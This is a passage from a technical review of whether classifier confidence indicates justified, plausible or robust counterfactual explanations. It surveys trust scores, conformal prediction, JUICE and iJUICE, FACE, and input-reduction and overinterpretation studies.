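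In their experiments, the trust score identified correct predictions better than the model's confidence did when the data had a small or moderate number of features. Data with many features was harder, and the results depended on whether they measured distance between raw inputs or between a network's internal representations.

Density estimates only measure how much training data there is around a point. The local outlier factor, or LOF, compares a point's distance from its neighbours with their distances from their own neighbours. The nearness ratio that Laugel and colleagues use is the LOF with one neighbour, restricted to correctly classified examples of the predicted class. The restriction matters in the iris forest, where a small unjustified square lies deep inside another class's territory. A density estimate over all the flowers would miss the square, while one over flowers of the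 predicted class would flag it. Either version would also flag the applicant who earns £10 million, although she is justified under logistic regression.

All these distance measures need the training data or similar labelled data. Anyone who has the training data could instead run Vulnerability Evaluation, which tests for a connection directly. The trust score takes much less computation, though, and avoids the sampling that becomes unreliable with many features.

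### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces a single predicted class with a set of classes, and guarantees that the set contains the true class at a chosen rate. To get 95% coverage, the bank could take 99 customers who were not used in training and compute 1 minus the probability that the classifier gave to each one's true class. It sorts these 99 numbers and takes the 95th smallest as a cutoff, q. For a new applicant, the set contains every class whose probability is at least 1 − q. Then

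P(true class is in the set) ≥ 0.95.

The guarantee requires only that the new applicant and the 99 customers be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. It holds even if the classifier is badly calibrated.

If q is 0.70, the set includes every class with a probability of at least 0.30. With two classes, the set therefore contains a single class exactly when the confidence is above 0.70, so treating a single-class set as a sign of reliability is the same as applying a confidence threshold. The empty cell in the three-tree forest would pass this threshold because its confidence is 1.

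The coverage is also an average over applicants. If 0.01% of them fall in a pocket and the set is wrong for every one, these errors use up only 0.01 of the 5 percentage points of error the bank allowed. And a counterfactual isn't exchangeable with past customers, because it comes from a search. Conformal prediction can use other scores, such as a distance to the training data, but it then misses whatever that distance misses.

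### An experiment that put several measures side by side

Delaney, Greene and Keane (2021), in *Uncertainty Estimation and Out-of-Distribution Detection for Counterfactual Explanations*, tested softmax confidence, Monte Carlo dropout, the LOF and the trust score on one image classifier. They trained the classifier on handwritten digits, where it reached 98.93% test accuracy, and then gave it small greyscale images of clothing from FashionMNIST. A good detector should flag these images as unfamiliar.

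Trust scores were significantly lower for images of clothes than for images of digits. Images the LOF flagged as outliers had a mean trust score of 0.971, against 1.319 for the rest. The network classified one image of trousers as a 7 with 99.21% confidence, but the image's trust score was 0.907. Delaney and colleagues conclude that softmax probabilities are a poor way to detect shifts like that from digits to clothes, and that trust scores are more reliable.

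The comparison is less decisive than it sounds. A significance test supports the trust score, but the evidence against softmax is mainly examples of confident mistakes. With test sets this large, even a small average difference can be statistically significant. How often each measure ranks a digit above a piece of clothing is not reported, so the size of the trust score's advantage is unknown.

In a second experiment, they used three methods to generate counterfactuals for the 107 test digits that the network misclassified. NUN-CF returns the nearest training image of another class. W-CF follows the approach of Wachter and colleagues and makes a small change that just crosses the decision boundary. Proto-CF steers the change towards a typical example of the new class. The average trust scores were 1.180 for NUN-CF, 1.017 for W-CF and 0.977 for Proto-CF. In the same order, the mean predictions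 under 100 passes of Monte Carlo dropout were about 0.93, 0.76 and 0.67.

NUN-CF leads partly because it returns real training images, and the trust score measures closeness to training images. W-CF's counterfactuals were uncertain by design because its target probability was 0.5. More importantly, these differences probably have little to do with justification. Laugel's adversarial digits were all justified on another network. If the same is true of this network, nearly all the counterfactuals from all three methods were justified, and the measures reflected blurriness, ambiguity or closeness to the boundary.

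### Tests against connectedness itself

To test whether any of these measures detects unjustified regions, a researcher would compare its values at points known to be justified or unjustified. Delaney, Nikolov and their colleagues didn't do this, and neither did Jiang's team, which studied whether predictions were correct.

Sokol and colleagues define connectedness in nearly the same way as Laugel and colleagues define justification, but then replace this definition with a measure of uncertainty: a counterfactual counts as well connected if the average epistemic uncertainty in a small ball around it is close to zero. They test ensembles of 20 networks on nine datasets and measure validity, similarity, sparsity, plausibility, discriminativeness and stability. They don't measure connectedness as first defined, so the experiments don't show whether low uncertainty is a good substitute for a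 path. The naive Bayes example suggests it can fail, since resampled copies of the model agree almost everywhere in a small ball around x = −10.

*Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition* (2025) also concerns a different property, the consistency of explanations. Across ten datasets, inputs with higher aleatoric uncertainty tended to have more consistent counterfactuals. This can help in choosing which explanations to rely on, and it goes against the intuition that confident predictions are the safest to explain. But consistent counterfactuals can still be unjustified, because a search could return them from the same unjustified region every time.

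*CARE* (2021), a method for generating counterfactuals, does check connectedness, with a clustering procedure based on that of Laugel and colleagues. It states that a counterfactual close to the data and connected to it will lie where the model has high confidence. This is a design assumption and is not true in general. The £45,000 answer meets both conditions, yet it sits on the decision boundary, where a continuous score is 0.5. Even if the assumption were true, it would not justify inferring a connection from high confidence, which is what a detector has to do.

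## Are counterfactual explanations better when their confidence is higher?

Even if confidence does not reliably detect unjustified regions, it may still be a useful target when generating counterfactuals. If high-confidence counterfactuals are usually more plausible, or more often remain valid after the model is retrained, a generator that targets them gives better explanations on average. Many generators already do this because a classifier's score is easy to query and optimise.

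### How generators aim for a score

Wachter and colleagues build the wanted score into the search. For an input x, they solve

min over x′, max over λ: λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′),

where f(x′) is the classifier's score at x′, y′ is a target score that the explainer chooses, and d is the distance from x. The weight λ sets how much reaching the target matters. In practice they solve for x′, raise λ, and repeat until f(x′) is close enough to y′. The search can get stuck, so they start it from several random positions and keep the best result.

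In their diabetes example, a small neural network computes a risk score from eight measurements, and the search looks for changes to a woman's measurements that would give her a score of 0.5. One counterfactual, with a two-hour serum insulin level of 154.3, scores 0.51. That score is close to 0.5 because 0.5 was the target, and it doesn't show whether real patients resemble the counterfactual.

The squared term penalises a score above the target y′ as much as one equally far below it. The distance term also favours an x′ close to x, so the search tends to stop at a score slightly short of y′. Anyone who needs the class to change should therefore set y′ a little beyond the decision threshold.

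A higher target costs distance. Suppose that, outside the flawed patch around £37,000, the bank's confidence in "will repay" depends on income alone and equals σ((income − 45) / 5), with income in thousands of pounds. To reach a confidence of t, the refused applicant needs an income of

45 + 5 · ln(t / (1 − t)).

| Target confidence | Income needed | Increase from £30,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | £45,000 | £15,000 |
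| 0.7 | £49,200 | £19,200 |
| 0.9 | £56,000 | £26,000 |
| 0.99 | £68,000 | £38,000 |
| 0.9999 | £91,100 | £61,100 |

Increasing the target confidence from 0.5 to 0.9 adds £11,000 to the raise she needs, and increasing it from 0.9 to 0.99 adds another £12,000. If no past customer earned more than £90,000, the salary in the last row is outside the range of the data. A higher target moves her towards typical customers who repaid up to a point, and then away from them.

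The change an applicant must make to reach a given confidence also depends on how steeply the score rises, which recalibration alters. If the bank applies temperature scaling with T = 2, every applicant gets the same decision as before, but a confidence of 0.9 now requires an income of £67,000 instead of £56,000. A threshold such as 0.9 therefore doesn't correspond to a fixed distance from the decision boundary or a fixed amount of nearby data.

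Other generators replace the squared term with cross-entropy, which is −ln p for a confidence of p in the wanted class. Wielopolski, Furman and colleagues (2024) point out in *Unifying Perspectives* that this loss keeps pushing towards 100% confidence, which can upset its balance with the other terms. In the loan case, minimising distance plus λ times the cross-entropy gives a confidence of 1 − 5/λ. The search stops at 0.9 with λ = 50 and at 0.99 with λ = 500. Raising λ to make sure that the class changes therefore also moves the counterfactual much further from the applicant's current situation.

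Researchers also use confidence to grade counterfactual explanations. The usual test of validity is whether the counterfactual changes the class. A catalogue of evaluation metrics from the German research centre DFKI lists confidence in the target class as a more nuanced alternative and credits it to Rasouli and Yu. Confidence is a reasonable measure of how firmly this classifier places the counterfactual in the new class, but using it to measure quality is circular, because a method that maximises confidence will score well whatever it returns. HCLS would score well despite its unjustified answers.

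### Does confidence bring plausibility?

Two counterfactuals can hit the same target score and differ completely in plausibility. Wachter and colleagues trained a network to predict law students' first-year grades and asked what would give each student an average predicted score. One student had a grade-point average of 3.7 and an entrance exam score of 48. With ordinary squared distance and race held fixed, the search changed these to −1.6 and 45.9, although no grade-point average can be negative. They then measured distance by dividing each change by how much the feature typically varies around its median. The new answer left the grade-point average at 3.7 and lowered the exam score to 32.4. The network, the student and the target were the same, so the improvement came entirely from the distance measure. (The network's output here is a predicted grade, not a classification confidence, but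 the search works in the same way.)

Schut, Key and colleagues (2021), in *Generating Interpretable Counterfactual Explanations By Implicit Minimisation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainties*, make the best case for confidence. They want counterfactuals that are realistic, meaning likely under the data for the target class, and unambiguous, meaning not borderline. By Bayes' rule, the first property splits into two factors:

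p(x′ | y′) ∝ p(y′ | x′) · p(x′).

The classifier's confidence estimates p(y′ | x′). The method uses epistemic uncertainty as a proxy for p(x′), the density of the data, because this uncertainty should be low near the training data and grow with distance from it. It measures uncertainty by the entropy of an ensemble's average prediction, which is low only if both epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty are low. Raising the ensemble's average confidence also lowers this entropy, so the search needs no separate term for plausibility.

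At each step, the algorithm finds the feature with the most influence on the ensemble's loss and changes that feature by a small fixed amount. It stops when the average confidence in the target class exceeds a threshold γ, or after a maximum number of steps. A user can also have it return nothing if the confidence never exceeds γ.

High density can't be inferred from low entropy wherever the networks agree without data, for example if they all extend the same trend to an applicant who earns £550,000. With two classes, the entropy of the average prediction carries the same information as the average confidence, so any protection against counterfactuals in such regions must come from using several networks.

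Schut and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits, breast cancer measurements and Boston Housing. They measured realism with IM1, which uses autoencoders, networks that compress an input and then reconstruct it. An autoencoder trained on one class reconstructs members of that class best. IM1 divides the reconstruction error of the target class's autoencoder by that of the original class's autoencoder. Lower is better, and a value below 1 means that the counterfactual looks more like its new class than its old one. In the table, JSMA is the adversarial attack they adapted to make their algorithm, and the prototype method steers each change towards a typical example of the target class. The brackets give the average distance from the input.

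| Dataset | JSMA | Prototype method | Schut and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1.11 (14.4) | 1.12 (47.7) | 0.98 (38.3) |
| Breast cancer | 1.06 (1.23) | 2.81 (1.27) | 0.89 (2.57) |
| Boston Housing | 1.50 (0.72) | 2.55 (0.73) | 0.85 (1.47) |

Their method has the best IM1 on all three datasets, and its counterfactuals lie 2 to 2.7 times as far from the input as JSMA's. Distance can't fully explain the better IM1, since the prototype method's counterfactuals were the furthest from the input on the digits and still had the worst IM1. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of confidence either, because the ablation study varied the number of networks and the use of adversarial training (adding adversarial examples to the training set), not γ. IM1 improved with more networks until there were about ten, and adversarial training improved it further but made the changes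 larger.

The study also doesn't test justification. Schut and colleagues rejected Vulnerability Evaluation because it doesn't scale to many features and because they were unsure that justification matches their notion of interpretability. The scaling objection is fair for digits but less convincing for Boston Housing, where Laugel and colleagues had already run the procedure.

#### Plausible to whom?

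Many methods also keep counterfactuals plausible by training a second model, called a surrogate, on the data. Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals*, object that the explanations then reflect what the surrogate has learned, when they should show what the classifier has learned. If the bank's classifier has a flawed patch at £36,000 and a surrogate steers every search away from it, the applicants get sensible advice but the explanations don't reveal the flaw.

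Altmeyer and colleagues' method, ECCCo, uses only properties of the classifier, so its counterfactuals are "only as plausible as the model permits". An implausible counterfactual may therefore accurately reflect a badly trained classifier. They report that ECCCo reconciles faithfulness with plausibility across their experiments.

It combines conformal prediction with energy-based modelling, which treats a classifier's raw outputs, or logits, as a rough measure of how typical an input is. This can recover information that softmax confidence discards. For example, softmax gives the same confidence for logits of 102 and 100 as for logits of 2 and 0. But an input can score as typical without resembling the data, because a ReLU network's largest logit can keep growing far from the data.

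Whether confident counterfactuals are more plausible depends heavily on how plausibility is measured. In *Does Target Class Matter?*, Kareem, Bosman and colleagues ran five generators on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10's small photographs, with nine network architectures and every possible target class. They compared three measures: IM1; the average structural similarity between a counterfactual and real images of the target class; and Moran's index, which is near 1 if neighbouring pixels have similar values, near 0 for random noise and near −1 for a checkerboard.

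The measures were weakly correlated at best. IM1 and similarity had a rank correlation of 0.014 on the digits and −0.066 on the photographs. A low IM1 and a high similarity are both good, so agreement would have produced a strongly negative correlation. Moran's index and similarity had correlations of 0.262 on the digits and 0.17 on the photographs, where agreement would have produced strongly positive ones. The prototype method had the best average IM1 of the five generators on both datasets but also the worst Moran's index, about 0.50 on each, compared with 0.68 to 0.70 for the others on digits and 0.82 to 0.87 on photographs. In one example, it left a visible checkerboard pattern in the corner of a digit.

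This weakens the result of Schut and colleagues, which depends on IM1 alone, since another measure might have ranked their method differently. Kareem and colleagues did not test whether confidence correlates with any of the three measures, and Nikolov's correlations between entropy and plausibility had opposite signs on different datasets. So there is some evidence that an ensemble's confidence can guide a search to more plausible counterfactuals, but little reason to expect this from a single classifier's score.

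Wielopolski and colleagues don't rely on confidence for plausibility. They require the density of the target class at the counterfactual to reach a threshold δ, and add the penalty

max(δ − p(x′ | y′), 0)

to the loss. The penalty falls to zero once the counterfactual is in a dense enough area, so unlike cross-entropy it stops pushing. To estimate the density they use a normalizing flow, a network that transforms a simple distribution into one that fits the data. This handles the applicant with £550,000 well, because her confidence can be as high as it likes without affecting the density there. It doesn't guarantee justification. A small cluster of training examples can make an area dense even if the classifier gets every one of them wrong.

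### Does the advice survive retraining?

Higher confidence seems most likely to help when the model is retrained. Suppose that each time the bank retrains, the income boundary lands at a random point around £45,000, with a standard deviation of £3,000. An applicant who follows the advice to reach £45,000 will satisfy about half of the retrained classifiers. At £49,200, where the original confidence was 0.7, she will satisfy 92% of them, and at £56,000, where it was 0.9, more than 99.9%. A confidence threshold therefore provides a safety margin when the model is smooth and its boundary moves only a little.

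The margin disappears if the region is an accident of training. In the earlier example, only three of the bank's 20 networks had the patch around £37,000. Advice based on that patch would have the same 0.9 confidence as the £56,000 advice, but only 15% of the networks would accept it.

Even in a region that persists, a counterfactual's confidence alone does not determine its distance from the decision boundary. A confidence of 0.9 corresponds to a logit of 2.2. If the logit changes by at most 0.2 per £1,000 nearby, the boundary is at least £11,000 away. If it can change by 2 per £1,000, the boundary might be only £1,100 away, and a shift of £3,000 could reverse the decision. Dividing the logit at the counterfactual by the steepest slope around it gives a guaranteed minimum distance to the boundary, which is the relevant measure if retraining moves the boundary sideways. If retraining instead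 raised or lowered all the logits by a similar small amount, confidence alone would determine which counterfactuals survive.

Black, Wang and Fredrikson (2022) studied this for neural networks in *Consistent Counterfactuals for Deep Models*. They retrained networks from different random starts or with one training example left out, and found that counterfactuals often failed on the new network. Moving further from the input did not reliably fix this. According to their analysis, whether a counterfactual still works after retraining depends on both the network's confidence and how quickly its output can change nearby. Their method, Stable Neighbor Search, therefore looks for points around which the network's output is also stable.

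Tree ensembles have no slope to measure, because their scores stay flat and then jump. In *Robust Counterfactual Explanations for Tree-Based Ensembles*, Dutta, Long and colleagues (2022) instead sample points around the counterfactual and compute

stability = average confidence − standard deviation of the confidence.

A point has high stability only if the classifier is confident all around it. Stability can therefore distinguish the centre of the three-tree forest's empty cell, (4.5, 5), from (14, 5), which lies among the real red examples. Confidence can't, because all the trees vote red at both points, giving a confidence of 1. To simplify the stability calculation, we replace the random sample with the point itself and four points 1.8 units to the left, right, above and below. For (4.5, 5), the shares of red votes are then 1, 1/3, 1/3, 2/3 and 2/3, with an average of 0.60 and a standard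 deviation of 0.25, so the stability is 0.35. For (14, 5), the stability is 1.

The result depends on how far out the samples go. Samples that stay inside the cell would also give it a stability of 1.

Sokol and colleagues' search also adds up the uncertainty over a small ball around the candidate point. While the target class has a probability below 0.5, the search raises that probability and lowers the epistemic uncertainty in the ball. Once the probability reaches 0.5, the search also lowers the aleatoric uncertainty, which moves the counterfactual away from areas of mixed outcomes. They expect the first stage to provide plausibility and connectedness, and the second to add robustness.

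A counterfactual can be unjustified even when its surroundings are stable. In the naive Bayes example with two bell curves, confidence in the unjustified region on the left is at least 0.98 within one unit of x = −6, and the region would usually reappear after retraining. A counterfactual there may be good enough for an applicant who only wants to know whether the bank will honor its advice, but not for someone who wants to know whether any real case supports that advice.

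### Looking for support directly

A generator can start from the training data instead of relying on high confidence to lead there. The simplest version returns the nearest training example that the classifier correctly puts in the other class, which is justified by definition but often far from the original input.

*FACE* (Poyiadzi, Sokol and colleagues, 2020) instead treats the data points as nodes of a graph and links those that lie close together, giving a link more weight if it passes through a sparse area. A shortest-path algorithm then finds the route with the lowest total weight from the applicant to a point in the target class that exceeds one threshold for confidence and another for density. Because the route runs through existing data points, each stage of the change resembles a real person. FACE still filters by confidence, but it cannot return a point in the £36,000 patch because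 no customer lies inside it.

FACE's path ends at a real example, which is a justified counterfactual if it is a training example that the classifier labels correctly. But a misclassified customer could also pass both of FACE's thresholds, and might be the only example in an unjustified region. The path itself doesn't justify the counterfactual, because it starts at the refused applicant and has to cross a decision boundary.

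#### How JUICE and iJUICE guarantee a connection

The algorithms JUICE and its successor iJUICE require counterfactuals to be justified. They also extend justification to tables with categorical features, which Laugel's definition excludes. Two points count as connected if a series of small changes, each to a single feature (such as switching from "tenant" to "homeowner"), leads from one to the other without ever changing the predicted class.

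JUICE starts at the closest suitable training example of the target class and moves towards the input without ever leaving that class. It changes yes/no and categorical features first, then ordered ones, then continuous ones in small steps. The result is therefore guaranteed to be connected to the starting example, but not necessarily to any other.

iJUICE considers several examples at once:

1. It picks the k training examples of the target class that are closest to the input, preferring those that differ from it in few features.
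2. For each example, it lists the combinations of feature values between the example and the input, with up to 100 steps for a continuous feature, and keeps the combinations that the classifier puts in the target class.
3. It links any two of these points that differ by one step in one feature.
4. It rules out points as answers if they would require an impossible change, such as a lower age, although a path may still pass through them.
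5. It computes each point's distance from the input.
6. An integer program, which is an optimisation over whole-number choices, selects the answer.

The last step minimises

λ · C − (1 − λ) · m / k,

where C is the distance from the input and m is the number of the k examples that connect to the chosen point. At least one must connect. With λ = 1 the program returns the closest justified point on the grid, and a lower λ favours points with more connections.

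In the loan case, with the customer at (49, 7) as the only example and steps of £1,000, the grid covers incomes from 30 to 49 and debts from 7 to 10. Removing the refusals leaves two groups of points, one in the patch and one with incomes of 45 or more. The groups are not connected, because every point with an income from 39 to 44 has been removed. The algorithm therefore skips (36, 10), although it is closer, and returns (45, 10), which reaches the customer in seven steps. It never uses the confidence score.

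The guarantee holds only at the grid's resolution, since a step can jump over a thin strip of another class. iJUICE spaces its steps so that about 1% of the data falls in each one, which makes them short where data is plentiful and long where it is sparse. A missed strip seems most likely in the sparse areas.

#### How well it worked

The iJUICE paper compares the method with ten others on 14 datasets, explaining a random forest or a neural network on each. iJUICE's counterfactuals ranked closest to the input on two of three distance measures suited to mixed features, and second to those of Growing Spheres on the third. Growing Spheres had one of the two worst combined rankings on justification and on whether the suggested changes were possible, while iJUICE did well on both. This suggests that requiring justification need not increase distance as much as the results for LORE-I implied.

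Some features of the comparison favour iJUICE, though. iJUICE minimised whichever distance the developers were measuring, while most of its competitors minimised straight-line distance. Growing Spheres came first when the developers measured straight-line distance. The developers also tested justification by looking for connections to only the ten closest training examples, on a coarser grid of ten steps per continuous feature. A competitor's counterfactual with a valid path only to a more distant example would have counted as unjustified.

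Justified counterfactuals weren't always practical. To move one man in a census dataset into the high-income class, iJUICE generated a counterfactual with more education, a new occupation and a different marital status.

#### When the supporting example is an outlier

A single training example is enough to justify a counterfactual, and that example may be an outlier. To measure how often this happens, JUICE's developers estimated the density of each target class and labelled the 5% of training examples with the lowest density as outliers. They then ran JUICE and checked which example justified each counterfactual. On average over the 14 datasets, 9.5% of the justifying examples were outliers, though the share was 47.3% on one census dataset and zero on two others.

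Since 5% of the examples are outliers by definition, a random choice would have picked one about 5% of the time. JUICE picked one nearly twice as often. A likely reason is that it starts from the training examples nearest to the other class, which are more likely to be unusual for their own class. Justification has the same weakness as confidence here, because a classifier whose training data includes one unusual customer can form a small region around that customer, which is justified but which most people would not want to base a decision on.

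iJUICE's answer is to ask for several justifying examples. In an artificial dataset, the developers surrounded an input with three regions that contained 2, 5 and 50 training examples, in order of distance, and set λ to 0.01 so that connections mattered far more than distance. With k up to 4, iJUICE chose the region with two examples. With k from 5 to 12 it chose the one with five, and from 13 on it chose the large one. Their standard setting of k = 10 would have stopped at the second region.

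In the main benchmark, λ was 1, so connections beyond the first played no role. Those results show that iJUICE finds close justified points, but they don't show that it avoids outliers. In a test of different λ values on a census dataset, values of 0.7 or 0.8 kept counterfactuals fairly close while connecting them to more than 40% of the k examples.

#### What a black-box explainer would lack

All of these methods need more than a classifier that answers queries. The table compares them.

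| Method | Role of confidence | What it needs besides predicted classes | Always justified? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter and colleagues | Must land near a chosen target | Scores, gradients and the spread of each feature | No |
| Schut and colleagues | Must exceed a threshold, averaged over an ensemble | An ensemble and its gradients | No |
| Wielopolski and colleagues | One term of the loss raises it | Gradients, and training data to estimate density | No |
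| FACE | Must exceed a threshold | Scores, real examples and a density estimate | Only if it ends at a correctly classified training example |
| iJUICE | None | Labelled training examples, and rules about which features can change and how | Yes, as far as the grid can show |

An auditor or an applicant outside the bank usually doesn't have the bank's training data. The bank does, so it has little excuse for relying on confidence when it could check for a connection to that data. It may still hold back, because an explanation that shows the customer who justifies it reveals details of that customer's finances.

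Computing time is another obstacle. If an applicant and a customer differ in five continuous features, the grid between them has ten billion points at 100 values per feature. iJUICE keeps the grid small by favoring examples that share most of their values with the input, which works for many tabular datasets but not for images.

### What greater trust shows

People might still find explanations better if they mention confidence. *Explaining Model Confidence Using Counterfactuals* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 180 online participants. Half saw predictions about people's income, and half saw predictions about whether employees would leave a company. In each half, 30 people saw no explanation, 30 saw a table of counterfactual examples, and 30 saw a graph of how confidence changed with a feature.

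These counterfactuals changed the classifier's confidence without changing its predicted class. In one example, the model predicted an income below $50,000 for a man in a service job, with a confidence of 57.8%. If he had been a manager, the model would have made the same prediction with a confidence of 30.1%. Le and colleagues defined confidence as the gap between the two class probabilities, so it can fall below 50%. Participants then picked which of three people would get the highest confidence, or declined to answer. They gained one point for a correct answer and lost two for a wrong one.

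Compared with no explanation, both kinds of explanation improved these scores and raised trust, which participants reported on a ten-point scale, in both prediction tasks. So the explanations helped people predict the model's confidence. But nobody checked whether participants trusted correct predictions more than wrong ones, and a person can learn when a classifier is confident without learning whether that confidence is justified.

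The classifier was also a logistic regression, which has no unjustified regions, so the study can't show how people would react to a confident counterfactual that no training example supports.

According to their written comments, however, some participants who saw graphs refused to extend a trend beyond the range of values shown, and answered that they didn't have enough information. Le and colleagues treat this as a limitation of the graphs and recommend showing every value that matters. These participants missed points because the trend does continue for a logistic regression, but their caution would have been sensible with a model whose behaviour changes outside the data.

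## Does high confidence show that the model relied on sensible evidence?

Feature attribution, like counterfactuals, is a common kind of explanation. It highlights the parts of the input that led to a decision, such as words in a sentence or pixels in a photograph. Many attribution methods measure how far the classifier's confidence falls when a part is missing, so they rely on confidence scores for incomplete inputs. Two studies cut inputs down to fragments and found that confidence often stayed high after they had removed everything a person would need to classify the input.

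### Removing words until the prediction changes

Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, start from a standard measure of a word's importance. For a sentence x with predicted label y, the importance of the word x_i is

g(x_i) = f(y | x) − f(y | x without x_i),

where f is the model's confidence. Their procedure, input reduction, deletes the least important word, recomputes the importances, and repeats this for as long as the prediction stays the same. To find the shortest possible input, they also try deleting any of the five least important words at each step.

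Feng and colleagues tested models on three tasks. In SQuAD, the model finds the answer to a question in a passage. In SNLI, it decides whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it, or does neither. In VQA, it answers a question about an image. They shortened the question or the second sentence and left the passage, first sentence or image intact.

Input reduction shortened the SQuAD question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" to the single word "did". The model still gave the right answer, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

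The table shows how short the inputs became and how well crowd workers scored on 200 examples per task, all of which the model had classified correctly. The SQuAD scores measure word overlap with the correct answer, and the others are the percentage of correct answers.

| Task | Average length after reduction | People, full input | People, reduced input |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 2.27 | 80.6 | 31.7 |
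| SNLI, "follows" | 1.50 (all SNLI) | 76.4 | 27.7 |
| SNLI, "neither" | | 55.4 | 52.7 |
| SNLI, "contradicts" | | 76.2 | 60.6 |
| VQA | 2.30 | 76.1 | 40.6 |

The model's confidence fell slightly on SQuAD and SNLI and rose on VQA. When workers had to choose between a reduced input and one of the same length with words deleted at random, they preferred the reduced one 42% to 62% of the time, so the two looked about equally meaningless to them.

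Input reduction removes the evidence against a prediction first, so confidence can rise even in a classifier that weighs words sensibly. Suppose a sentiment classifier adds up word weights and applies the sigmoid function σ. For "great film, sadly short", with weights of 2.0, 0.3, −0.6 and −0.4, its confidence in "positive" is σ(1.3), or 0.79. Deleting "sadly" and then "short" raises it to 0.91. The SQuAD example is worrying because only "did" remains, not because confidence rose.

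Another SQuAD question asked where the Broncos practised for the Super Bowl, and the passage named practice sites for two teams. The model ranked "Broncos" as the least important word. Removing it made it unclear which team the question meant, but the confidence stayed around 0.9. A heatmap would therefore leave "Broncos" unhighlighted. Feng and colleagues attribute this to the model, not the heatmap, which correctly shows that the model barely used the word.

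Checking for justification would not catch these fragments either if deleting a word counts as one of the small changes that JUICE allows. Each deletion keeps the predicted class, so a chain of single-word changes connects the fragment to the original input. Any fragment made this way from a correctly classified training example is therefore justified, even if it is meaningless.

### Keeping only a few pixels

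Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, did something similar with photographs. They looked for a sufficient input subset, meaning a minimal set of pixels S such that

f_c(x_S) ≥ τ,

where f_c is the confidence in the predicted class c, x_S is the image with every pixel outside S replaced by an average value, and τ is a threshold.

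The search repeatedly blanks out the pixel whose loss lowers the confidence least, until the whole image is blank. It then restores the pixels in reverse order until the confidence reaches τ. For the small photographs of CIFAR-10, the search removes one pixel at a time. Doing the same for an ImageNet photograph with 89,401 pixels would take about 4 billion queries, so Carter and colleagues use the gradient to choose 100 pixels at a time for ImageNet.

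With τ = 0.99, the CIFAR-10 networks needed less than 5% of the pixels on average, or about 50 out of 1,024. With τ = 0.9, Inception v3, an ImageNet network, needed 9.14% on average. The ImageNet pixels were mostly near the borders of the photographs, away from the objects that determine the class. In a photograph of a pizza, for example, they outlined the plate and the table behind it.

Four people tried to classify CIFAR-10 images with only the top-ranked 5% of pixels visible. They got 19.2% right, compared with 10% for guessing and about 94% for people who see the full images. The networks' confidence was on average 0.012 to 0.035 higher on these fragments than on the full images. Carter and colleagues take these results as a sign of severe "overinterpretation", their term for finding strong evidence where a person sees nothing meaningful. But the search selected pixels for their effect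 on confidence, so the high confidence is partly a product of the search, as it was for the noise images that Hein and colleagues optimised.

### Real cues or unfamiliar inputs?

The models may rely on cues that look meaningless to people but predict the class in real data. Or the fragments may be so unlike the training data that confidence on them is no evidence of how the model handles a normal input. Carter and colleagues favour the first explanation, while Feng and colleagues mainly attribute the high confidence to poor uncertainty estimates for unfamiliar inputs.

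Carter and colleagues checked whether the selected 5% of pixels contained real cues by training new networks on those pixels alone and testing them on the selected pixels of new images. If the pixels were meaningless, the new networks should do badly. The table gives the test accuracy for three kinds of network.

| Network | Full images | Selected 5% of pixels | Random 5% of pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
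| ResNet20 | 92.5% | 92.5% | 50.3% |
| ResNet18 | 95.2% | 95.0% | 51.3% |
| VGG16 | 93.7% | 92.6% | 53.7% |

The selected pixels carry information about the class, but some of it may come from how they were selected. The original network picks the pixels of each test image to support its own prediction, so the pattern of visible pixels can reveal that prediction. This is likely, because when Carter and colleagues trained a ResNet20 on pixels that a ResNet18 had selected, it reached 94.9% accuracy, although the same kind of network reaches only 92.5% on full images. Removing 95% of every image shouldn't make a network more accurate, but the result would make sense if the ResNet20 had learned to infer the ResNet18's prediction from the pattern, since the ResNet18 itself scores 94.8% on those pixels.

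The fragments also transferred badly between networks trained only on full images. One ResNet18 classified its own fragments with 94.8% accuracy, but a second ResNet18, trained from a different random start, classified them with only 25.8% accuracy. Carter and colleagues infer that the data contain many different patterns and that each network learns its own selection. The low accuracy could also arise because the fragments exploit quirks of one network.

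The evidence of shared cues is better for text. Feng and colleagues gave 150 reduced SNLI inputs to a model with a different architecture, and it made the same prediction 81.3% of the time. They also cite earlier work that found models can learn SNLI from the second sentence alone, because the people who wrote those sentences left patterns that predict the label. In SQuAD, the passage may offer only a few plausible answers, so a model might pick the right one while barely using the question.

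Even when a fragment contains a real cue, it shows only what the model could have relied on to classify the full input. An image can contain several separate sets of pixels that are each enough for the classification, and the search for a sufficient subset returns one of them.

The size of a sufficient subset provides some information that confidence doesn't. At every threshold Carter and colleagues tried, misclassified images had smaller sufficient subsets than correctly classified ones. This was despite the networks being less confident on the misclassified images, which would normally mean that they needed more pixels to reach a given threshold. A prediction that can be made from very few pixels therefore deserves more suspicion than one that needs many, even at the same confidence.

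### What the remedies change

Feng and colleagues fine-tuned their models to be uncertain about fragments. They maximised

Σ log f(y | x) + λ Σ H(f(y | x̃)),

where the first sum runs over ordinary training examples x and the second over their reduced versions x̃. H is again the entropy, and λ sets the balance between the two goals.

After fine-tuning, accuracy on full inputs barely changed, so high confidence on fragments wasn't necessary for good performance. The fragments grew from an average of 2.27 words to 4.97 on SQuAD, but only from 1.50 to 2.20 on SNLI. The question about Tesla, previously reduced to "did", now shrank to "spend Astor money on ?", with a confidence of 0.52. People's scores on the reduced SQuAD questions rose from 31.7 to 51.6. Fine-tuning on randomly shortened inputs of the same lengths brought no improvement, so the gains depended on training with the particular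 fragments that the search finds.

Simpler remedies helped less. Feng and colleagues ran input reduction on versions of the SQuAD model saved after each round of training and got similar results from the early ones, which counts against overfitting as the cause. They also argue that temperature scaling can't correct confidence on individual inputs. When Carter and colleagues tried temperature scaling, the sufficient subsets grew slightly but still made no sense to people.

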